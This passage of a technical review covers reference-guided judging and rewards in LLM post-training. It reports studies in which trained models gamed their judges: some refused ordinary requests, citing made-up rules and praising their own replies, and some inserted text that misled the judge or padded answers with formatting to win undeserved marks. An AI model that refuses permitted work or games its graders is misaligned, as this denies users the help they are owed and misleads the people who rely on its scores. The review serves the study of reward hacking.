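| Fine-tuning, then DPO with self-judge and reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers produced 48% to 65% of the total gain from fine-tuning and reference-guided DPO. Showing the self-judge the reference added about 5 points on AlpacaEval for both models. It added 4.9 and 2.3 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of two to three points. The self-judge without a reference is an imperfect baseline because it had already been trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers and may have favoured similar ones.

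ROUGE and BERTScore reward only resemblance to the reference. On Arena-Hard, ROUGE raised Llama's score by 9.9 points, nearly as much as the 11.6 points from the reference-free self-judge. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, ROUGE added only 2.5 points. The difference might be due to longer answers or to Arena-Hard's larger share of coding and maths questions. Shi and colleagues don't report output lengths.

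Results by question type suggest that the reference improved content. It helped both models substantially with coding and maths, where a correct solution gives the judge something definite to check answers against. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less.

They repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3's references | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini's references | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3's references | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini's references |
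|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with self-judge, no reference | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with self-judge and reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The paper concludes that reference-guided judging helps whichever model writes the references. Both benchmarks show gains, but their sizes are hard to reconcile. Showing the judge GPT-4o-mini's references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The final AlpacaEval score of 44.4 is also lower than the 49.2 that Llama reached by training with ArmoRM alone, without references.

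Changing the author of the references therefore changed the result by 28.7 points on one benchmark and 0.4 on the other. Either better content or graders' preference for one author's style could produce such a gap. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the trained models' outputs with each author's writing, but Shi and colleagues report only win rates.

### BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues used BLEU rather than a judge as the reward in GRPO training. From a pool of 50,000 questions, they trained on the 5,000 for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The pool came from a public collection called Tulu 3. People wrote 45% of its references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote most of the rest.

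The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini graded all the benchmarks, and the creative score comes from part of one of them, WildBench.

| Training | Benchmark average | Creative tasks | Tokens per answer | Answers with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 51.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 60.4 | 947 | 48% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 67.2 | 554 | 91% |
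| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 66.7 | 686 | 71% |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model, but its advantage over fine-tuning depended on how long the fine-tuning lasted. When the researchers fine-tuned for as many steps as GRPO had taken, the fine-tuned model's average rose to 45.8. Jiang and colleagues, who fine-tuned for three passes over the data, also found that fine-tuning beat BLEU. In their tests, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BLEU lowered its average from 40.9 to 39.4.

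Some of the gain from training with BLEU was in the content of the answers. Chang and colleagues extracted factual claims from the models' answers to three sets of questions and checked them against web search results, a test that depends less on a grader's taste than a benchmark win rate does. On FreshQA, the search results supported 64% of the claims from the model trained with BLEU, 57% from the fine-tuned model and 56% from the model trained with a reward model. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share on the other two sets, by smaller margins.

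The creativity scores are less informative about style. They are GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of one answer to each creative request, so a model that gave every story the same structure could still score well. The ranking also changed with the starting model. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning scored 66.8, BLEU 66.4 and the reward model 63.3.

In the human evaluation, two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so they would exceed 50% if the models won equally often and sometimes tied. The results suggest that the two models performed about equally well, though agreement between the raters was only fair.

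### Openers that the references didn't contain

Before that evaluation, Chang and colleagues removed stock openers that might have revealed which model had written an answer. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B version began 52% that way. The versions trained with a reward model opened with "Sure!" instead, in 35% of answers from the 7B model and 71% from the 3B model.

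The BLEU-trained Qwen outputs often contain "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references do. The word is also rare in outputs from the untrained Qwen models and all the Llama versions. The researchers think GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from Qwen's original training. This may have happened because the untrained model sometimes gave irrelevant answers. If answers that began with "Certainly!" were usually relevant, they would have earned higher BLEU scores, and training would have reinforced the opener along with relevance.

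Similarly, the paper gives length and markdown figures for the trained models but not for the references or the untrained models, so the figures don't show which outputs moved closer to the references.

### Results by reference author

Chang and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on references from different authors, using 1,000 questions.

| Who wrote the references | Average length in tokens | Benchmark average |
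|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3's mixture of people and models | Not reported (maximum 512) | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not reported | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

A version with five references per question, from every author in the table except Llama, scored 44.2.

The strength of the model that wrote the references mattered surprisingly little. References from the small Llama-3.1-8B were almost as good as Claude's. The researchers report a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement with human preferences when using a writer's references and the performance of the model trained on them. They call this moderately strong, but with only five reference writers it could easily be chance.

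Training with Gemini's references barely improved on the untrained average of 34.3, possibly because the references were too long. They averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 during training. Most of its answers would therefore have incurred BLEU's brevity penalty, so training would have favoured answers that used all 512 tokens, even unfinished ones. No experiment tested this explanation.

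These models would be ideal for measuring style convergence because they differ only in which model wrote their references, but the paper reports only their benchmark scores. If the copy trained on Claude's references wrote more like Claude than the copy trained on DeepSeek's did, and the DeepSeek-trained copy wrote more like DeepSeek, that would show that the references' style had carried over.

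### Rewarding style on purpose

Jiang and colleagues intended their model to learn style from the references. Their method, RLVRR, averages a content reward and a style reward, both derived from answers by GPT-4o-mini.

For the content reward, GPT-4o-mini picks out keywords from the reference for each of M key points. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. A program then finds the keywords in the output and compares the two sequences, keeping their order and any repetitions:

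$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_r^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_r^m|,\,|K_y^m|)}$$

K_r and K_y are the keyword sequences in the reference and the output, |K_r| and |K_y| are their lengths, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L.

Suppose one key point of the letter to Sam is the nature of the problem, and the reference's keywords are "dog", "barking", "eleven" and "week". An output with all four in that order scores 1. If it mentions the dog five times, its sequence has eight keywords and the score falls to 4/8, which discourages padding. But "All week your dog has been barking past eleven" scores only 3/4, because "week" comes first, and an output that said "making a noise" instead of "barking" would get no credit for that keyword. The content reward therefore also favours the reference's wording and order.

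For the style reward, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six small programs that check features of the reference, and gives them weights that add up to 1. For the 180-word letter, the checks might be "140 to 220 words" (0.5), "three or four paragraphs" (0.3) and "no headings" (0.2). The three-sentence letter, written as one paragraph, would score 0.2 for style even if Sam would rather receive it.

The researchers removed each reward in turn while training Qwen2.5-3B. MT-Bench uses a 1 to 10 scale, and the other benchmarks use a 0 to 100 scale.

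| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 22.0 |
| Style only | 9.6 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 35.5 | 28.6 |
| Content only | 19.6 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 50.1 | 36.6 |
| Both | 23.7 | 35.3 | 7.6 | 51.2 | 37.7 |

The content reward clearly mattered more, but adding the style reward raised the average across the five benchmarks from 28.3 to 31.1. The paper concludes that presentation is essential to a good answer. The gains were larger on benchmarks where a judge chooses the better of two answers, at 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on AlpacaEval. Scores rose by only 1.1 points on IFEval, where programs check whether the answer followed explicit instructions, and on FollowBench, where programs and a judge check this. Readers may share the judge's preferences, but the study didn't include reader ratings.

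Keyword order also mattered for answer length. When the researchers counted only the share of keywords that appeared in an output, the model wrote extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible, and the average fell to 17.8. With the full method, answers grew longer at first and then shorter.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on training for empathetic conversation, also suggests that a reference can delay reward hacking. When a reward model called WorldPM scored outputs without a reference, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the estimated probability that an output was better than a fixed good answer, hacking began after about 4,000. The fixed answer may not explain the whole delay, because a probability can't exceed 1, while WorldPM's ordinary score was unscaled.

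### Did the outputs move towards the references?

Jiang and colleagues tracked style during training with a reward that measures how many of the reference's features an output shares. This style reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 60 steps, while the content reward kept rising slowly. The model therefore converged on the references' length and layout, as the researchers intended. The style reward doesn't cover tone or phrasing.

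After training, Jiang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to new questions with the references. The average similarity in meaning was 0.78 for the RLVRR-trained model and 0.76 for a model fine-tuned on references. The RLVRR-trained model's answers also shared more wording with the references. The researchers interpret this as better generalisation, but it could equally mean that RLVRR was better at making the model write like GPT-4o-mini on new questions. Comparing the outputs with equally good answers by another author would help to distinguish the two explanations.

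*Character-R1* (2026) rewards role-playing models partly for overlap with a reference. It argues that random sampling during training prevents the models from reproducing the reference exactly. That may be true, but a model can adopt a reference's style without repeating any of its sentences.

### The claim that variety survives

Jiang and colleagues also claim that RLVRR doesn't reduce diversity. They sampled five answers to each benchmark question and measured Self-BLEU, the BLEU overlap among a model's own answers. Lower scores mean more varied wording. RLVRR scored 24.0, the model trained with a reward model scored 23.9, and the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 23.7.

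These results show that RLVRR's answers to a given question were about as varied in wording as those of two other trained models. They don't support the paper's further claim that RLVRR increases diversity relative to other reward strategies, because training with a reward model produced slightly more varied answers.

Self-BLEU is also a poor measure of variety in length and layout, the kind most at risk. Five letters to Sam could each have 180 words, three paragraphs and a compliment about the dog, and still score as varied because they share few runs of words. Self-BLEU also compares only answers to the same question, so it would miss a model that used the same layout for every question. Measuring the spread of lengths and layouts would be a better test, since the style reward acts on those directly.

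### Graders that may prefer the reference's style

All three training studies rely heavily on benchmarks that OpenAI models grade. If training moves outputs towards a style that the grader prefers, scores will rise even when the content stays the same. The problem is worse when the grader is related to the model that wrote the references.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this bias. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. Then the three large models judged contests between the students. For teachers A and B, the leakage score is

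$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

where w_AA is the win rate of A's student when A is the judge, and w̄_A is the average of that and the same student's win rate when B is the judge. If each student wins 64% of the time with its own teacher judging and 36% with the other, the score is 28%.

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
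|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both judges in a pair compared the same two students, so the gap reflects the judges' preferences. It was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two rate similar answers highly. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model.

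Li and colleagues define preference leakage in terms of features such as style, format and wording. They found more of it in the smallest students and suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as format. But this experiment didn't isolate the effect of style. A student may also inherit its teacher's factual mistakes, which the teacher would then accept when judging.

In the RLVRR experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, and GPT-4.1-mini, also an OpenAI model, graded most of the benchmarks. The table shows Jiang and colleagues' results from training models that could already follow instructions well.

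| Starting model | Arena-Hard (judge) | IFEval (programs) | Knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 36.5 | 54.9 → 61.3 | 71.6 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1 → 55.8 | 69.7 → 70.3 | 82.4 → 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.3 → 52.3 | 76.8 → 77.7 | 69.3 → 70.2 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by 17 to 19 points for all three models, while IFEval scores rose by less than a point for two of them. The last column is a less fair comparison, because training on open-ended requests would not be expected to improve multiple-choice scores much. IFEval tests only instructions that a program can check, so its scores would not reflect other gains in helpfulness.

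Resemblance to GPT-4o-mini can't explain all of the Arena-Hard gain, because training the same models with a reward model that saw no references also produced gains of 15 to 17 points. The reward model and the grader may both give higher scores to certain layouts, or both kinds of training may have produced better answers.

Leakage might also help explain the strange results with GPT-4o-mini's references in Shi and colleagues' experiment. The references did almost as well as DeepSeek-V3's on Arena-Hard, which GPT-4o graded, but far worse on AlpacaEval, which an older version of GPT-4 graded, so coming from the same company as the grader evidently wasn't enough. Chang and colleagues found little sign of leakage. With GPT-4.1-mini grading, references written by OpenAI's o4-mini did only half a point better than Claude's.

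### Training runs that measured style directly

The best measurements of style during training come from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's word probabilities instead of a score. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a self-distillation method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a correct answer.

*RLCSD* (2026) examined what such a teacher passes on in mathematics. It separated task tokens, such as numbers and operators, from style tokens, such as formatting and linking words. Reading a correct solution shifted the teacher's signal by an average of 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, so most of the shift had little to do with the correct answer. Reading the solution also made the teacher's phrasing shorter and more assertive. These figures measure the signal the student receives, and the student might not follow all of it.

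*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tracked how a student model's style changed during training. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own solutions and adjusted its word probabilities towards those of a smaller teacher, Qwen3-4B. The researchers compared the student's style on 30 competition maths problems with that of the teacher and of another Qwen3-8B, which they had trained separately with GRPO. The student was closer to the other Qwen3-8B in all five categories of style after 30 updates, but closer to the teacher in all five after 150. Neither comparison model changed between these measurements, so the student's style must have moved towards the smaller model's.

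Convergence isn't always so complete. *DualOPSD* (2026) compared nine formatting features, including headings, bullet points and bold text, in a self-distillation experiment. After 100 training steps, students of three sizes still differed from a fixed teacher by about 0.8 standard deviations. The method limits the largest differences that the student can learn from, partly because the teacher's style is different, and this may have slowed convergence. When the teacher could also adapt, the distance was between 0.27 and 0.47. The teacher had moved towards the student, so a small distance doesn't by itself show that the student has changed its style.

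Moving towards a reference doesn't reliably improve a model either. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how far training shifted a student model's word predictions in the direction set by the reference. On one set of maths problems, larger shifts went with better results. On a set of science questions, the shift was largest for the smallest student, which would have done better trained without the reference.

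All of these student models trained on a teacher's probabilities for every word. A judge gives a whole answer a single score, which carries much less information about wording. A reference-based reward may therefore change style more slowly than these results suggest.

The choice of measure matters too. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that overall similarity between texts often failed to identify which model had taught a student. Perplexity was no more reliable, and summaries by Gemma's own student had much higher perplexity under Gemma than those by other models' students. Counts of common words and formatting features may work better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used 150 common words and 16 punctuation, sentence and formatting features, and found that every Claude, GPT and Gemini model it tested was closest to another model from the same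 company. Two random halves of one model's texts differed by about 0.2 on the paper's scale, so a difference that small may not reflect a real change in style.

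## Loops driven by a judge's preferences and errors

A loop can go wrong without copying anyone's style. If the judge has no reference, or has one but doesn't hold the outputs to it, the outputs move towards whatever else the judge rewards. A judge that writes comments can also make outputs worse without rewarding anything, because a model may act on comments that are wrong.

### Training against a judge without a reference

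Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against than judges that score immediately. To compare the two kinds, they used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and were then rewarded for scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The judges received only the instruction and the answer, with no reference.

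Three small models were then trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During these runs, the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored the models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

Most of the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalising the model for straying from its starting point didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising.

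An ordinary accuracy test of the judges would not have predicted this. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
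| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Peak, then fall |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge did, but training against the 4B judge gave much higher final scores. But when Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge, they found that the model was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay about good habits, it declined, cited a rule that it had made up, and praised its own reply. gpt-oss-120b gave the reply a 9. The researchers tried several times to rewrite the judge's prompt so that it would catch this pattern, but none of the attempts worked.

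The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing requests in a newer version of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on those requests and 86.2% on difficult technical ones. Its answers contained text that misled the judge about what the user had asked for.

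For technical requests, the Arena-Hard judge must write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 copied the Llama model's answer as its own. This copying is more extreme than in Zheng and colleagues' maths test, and is another reason to have a judge write its reference before it sees the candidates.

The name "gold-standard" is therefore misleading. The rising scores meant that gpt-oss-120b shared a weakness with the judges trained to imitate its reasoning, and there were no human ratings to correct it. The falling scores in the other runs come from the same judge, so they are also uncertain evidence about quality. Results varied between runs, and the two Qwen models trained with reasoning judges did less well on Arena-Hard.

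A reference might have helped here, because a refusal looks nothing like a good essay about habits. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and in another case a reference did not help.

### A judge with an answer key

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-4o marked each answer using a prompt that contained the correct answer, worked examples and detailed rules for borderline cases. The reward was 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 otherwise.

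The share of answers marked correct barely changed for about 400 steps, then rose sharply, including on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the model had never trained on. The training curves show a rise from about 5% to 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the share was only 31.3%, and the post doesn't explain the difference. Su checked this sample by searching each answer for the reference answer or its main words.

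| Version of Qwen3-4B | Marked correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |

About 85% of the answers that GPT-4o marked correct did not contain the reference answer. (The post's summary says 6.7% of the "correct" answers contained it, but in the table 6.7% is the share of all answers.) The search could have missed a few correct answers in unusual wording, but that can't explain such a large gap. The judge's results were also consistent, averaging 33.1% over five repeats with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

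On HotpotQA, 59% of the answers now had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of made-up background, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and used more bullet points and bold type.

To test whether presentation alone could fool the judge, Su had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to other models' answers without changing what they said. The share of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This supports the explanation, but Su doesn't report searching the reformatted answers for the reference, so GPT-4o may have corrected some of them. The invented background may also have mattered, since 17.3% is well short of 31.3%.

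The case matters because the setup followed the usual advice. The questions had short, definite answers, and the judge had the answer key. SimpleQA was also held out of training, but this gave no protection because the judge used in training also graded the SimpleQA answers.

It isn't clear why GPT-4o failed to use the key. Su suspects the long grading prompt and has since replaced it with a five-line prompt for judging only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem hasn't come back in many later runs, but it appeared in only one run in 16 with the old prompt. At that rate, twenty runs would all be clean by chance about 27% of the time.

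*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) set out to study such failures. In 12 of 36 training runs, models exploited judges that had a reference, but only on hard problems and only after the researchers had seeded the model with the exploits. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward may be the only one in its group, and GRPO then gives it a very large weight. Su's model fits this pattern, since GPT-4o marked only 24% of its HotpotQA answers correct before training.

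### Prompts tuned to a strict or a lenient judge

In prompt optimisation, a judge's habits shape the instructions, which in turn shape the outputs. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* compares a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, with a more lenient one, Qwen3-32B. The questions come from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a collection of law exams from the University of Zurich. Professors wrote the reference answers, and Fan and colleagues tuned the judging prompt to track how well an answer follows the legal structure of the reference. Both judges therefore had references, but they applied them with different severity.

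The loop ran for six rounds. In each round, a model answered each of 60 questions four times, and the judge scored the answers. The same model then looked at the answers that scored worse than those given under the original prompt, criticised the current prompt and edited it. The version that scored best on 240 other questions went into the next round. The table shows the gain over the original prompt on 2,541 new questions, in points out of 100.

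| Model answering | Tuned with strict, scored by strict | Tuned with lenient, scored by strict | Tuned with strict, scored by lenient | Tuned with lenient, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

When two prompts for the same model were scored by the same judge, the prompt tuned with the lenient judge won seven of eight comparisons, some by less than a point. Even a team that cared only about the strict judge's scores would usually have done better to tune with the lenient one. The researchers emphasise that prompts tuned with the lenient judge gained more when moved to the strict judge than the other way round, but that comparison is less clean because it mixes two marking scales.

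The content of the prompts may explain this. The strict judge mostly objected to things answers should have left out, so its prompts filled up with prohibitions and details from particular cases, such as how to treat one kind of partnership under one tax rule. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions. Its prompts gave the model a general order of work, such as first deciding what type of question it faced, and allowed it to skip steps that didn't apply. These general instructions are more likely to help with a new question.

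The study doesn't establish whether leniency is the cause. It compares only two judges, which differ in much besides severity, and it includes only one optimisation run for each combination of judge and model. The margins of error, about half a point, account for variation in the test questions but not between runs. Scoring by the lowest mark from a panel of three judges didn't combine the advantages of the lenient and severe judges. It raised Qwen3-32B's score by only 0.8 points, which the researchers attribute to the judges' conflicting complaints.

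The researchers read the ten answers with the largest gains to check whether the improvement was real. They found that fuller, legally plausible analysis had replaced weak answers, and that all ten answers had become longer. But these ten were the most likely to show a real improvement, so they are weak evidence about the average gain of a few points. The gains under a second judge are better evidence that the prompts weren't just exploiting one judge's quirks. However, both judges used the same grading prompt and may both favour long answers.

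A wrong reference can harm a prompt more directly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that one corrupted label led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that the outputs would match the label.

### Revision on false complaints

A judge's scores can drift away from quality even in a revision loop that trains no model. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge and revised each essay five times. The judge had a rubric and two sample essays with scores. Its scores for the revised essays rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. The graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

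A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores evidently depended on the judge seeing the conversation, including its own earlier advice. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now very old.

Kumar and colleagues avoided an inflated score by checking every revision with a program. Their main test used 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote the responses and later revised them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed faults in each response, either with or without access to the instruction. The revising models always had the instruction.

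They ran the same loop on short factual questions with a background passage missing, and on arithmetic with the problem itself missing.

| Feedback | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
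| True list of defects | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, feedback from the judge that was not shown the instruction did far more harm than no feedback. With its feedback, the models fixed 90 constraints, about as many as the 98 they fixed when simply told to revise. But they broke 331 constraints that they had already met, compared with 56 without feedback. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while making edits aimed at something else.

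On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round, from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. When the models acted only on the most serious complaint, the first round's loss shrank from about 10 points to 4.

Few teams would hide the whole task from a judge. A more realistic mistake is to show it the user's request and forget the system prompt. When Kumar and colleagues removed only the constraints from the request shown to the judge, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points after one round, and two repeats gave almost the same result. The loss on factual questions is also realistic, since that judge saw the question and lacked only the background passage. But the models did nearly as badly on these questions when they were simply told to revise.

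The order was reversed in arithmetic, where telling the model to revise did more harm than any other feedback. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in this test, spoiled 69 of its 265 correct solutions when told to revise. The researchers suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it has complied, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it treats the request to revise as a hint that the answer is wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

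The true list of defects gave the best results on every task, partly because it came from the checking program and so triggered no revision when an answer was correct. Much of its value came from leaving those answers unchanged. For factual questions and arithmetic, it was only an answer key, which showed the model that its answer was wrong but not why.

The benefit of showing the judge the material depended on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, showing it the material raised the results by 7, 16 and 6 points on the three tasks. Without the material, Haiku's feedback lowered all three, as Gemini's had. A stronger model doing the revising might also reject more of the false complaints, but these experiments did not test one.

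### How these failures differ from style convergence

The letter to Sam about his dog shows what each failure might look like in practice.

| | Convergence on a reference's style | Drift along a judge's preferences | Damage from false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the letter | It grows to 180 words and praises the dog, like the reference | It gains headings, or a closing note on how considerate it is | It loses the time of the barking, because the judge called that detail unsupported |
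| Where the loop leads | To an existing text, slowing down as it gets close | To whatever the judge scores highest, which nobody may have seen before | Away from correct content, with new losses each round |
| What the judge's score does | Rises | Rises | It may do anything, since no score decides which revision to keep |
| How bad it can get | No worse in style than the reference | Useless outputs with top marks | Worse than no feedback |

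A team could miss the first two failures for a long time because, as the third row shows, both look like progress on the team's own chart. The last row suggests that convergence is often the mildest of the three failures, at least when the reference is good. A model that writes too much like DeepSeek-V3 still answers the question, whereas Liu and colleagues' model refused to.

A team can't tell which failure to expect just from knowing that the judge has a reference. Su's judge had short reference answers, but the trained model's answers became long and heavily formatted. The judge rewarded them because of a preference, when the reference should have taken precedence.

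False complaints could also cause convergence, even if the judge doesn't favour the reference's style. The news-summary test suggested that a judge may treat facts missing from a reference as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues didn't run a revision loop on those summaries, but a model that acted on such complaints would presumably cut the facts the reference leaves out. After a few rounds, its summary would presumably contain mostly the same facts as the reference.

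## Detecting and reducing convergence on a reference's style

To find out how much of a loop's gain comes from copying its references' style, a team can rewrite the references in a different style without changing their content and measure how much of the gain remains.

### A style-swap test

The team first lists what each reference should contain, then writes every reference in two styles. Set A might be short, plain prose, and set B might have headings, bullet points and a friendly opening. Someone has to check that both versions make the same claims, because a fact that appears in only one set would spoil the comparison.

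The team then runs the same loop twice from the same starting model, once with each set. Finally, the judge scores the starting model and both trained models on new questions, using each set of references in turn. These marks out of 10 are invented:

| Outputs from | Scored with set A | Scored with set B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Loop that used set A | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Loop that used set B | 6.7 | 7.8 |

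Scored with the set they trained on, the two models average 7.8, a gain of 1.8 points. Scored with the other set, they average 6.8, a gain of only 0.8. If S_AB is the score of the loop that used set A when the judge has set B, the part of the gain that depends on matching the references' style is

$$\frac{(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})}{2} = \frac{15.6 - 13.6}{2} = 1.0$$

The other 0.8 points may not come from better content either, because both models might have learned another trait that the judge scores highly, such as a confident tone. A judge from another model family should therefore score the same outputs. Human readers should also compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, without seeing a reference or knowing which model wrote which answer.

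The next table, also invented, shows four results that would look identical on the team's own chart. Both judges gave the starting model 6.0.

| What the loop mainly produced | Loop's judge, same references | Loop's judge, swapped references | Other judge, swapped references | Readers who prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 65% |
| The references' style | 7.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 51% |
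| Some of each | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 57% |
| Whatever its judge likes | 7.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 50% |

If readers prefer the model trained on set B to the one trained on set A, and both get the same facts right, then set B's style is an improvement and the team may want to keep it.

If two models' marks on the same question typically differ by 2 points, the average difference over 400 questions has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. For 400 reader comparisons, the margin is about 5 percentage points. These margins don't account for differences between training runs, so the team should run each loop two or three times.

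A version that uses best-of-n sampling requires no training, so it takes much less compute. The team samples 16 drafts per question, picks the best one using set A, picks again from the same drafts using set B, and compares the picks. This measures the effect of only one round of selection.

### Signs to watch during a run

A team can track length, headings, bullet points and common openings after every round. It should record their spread as well as their average.

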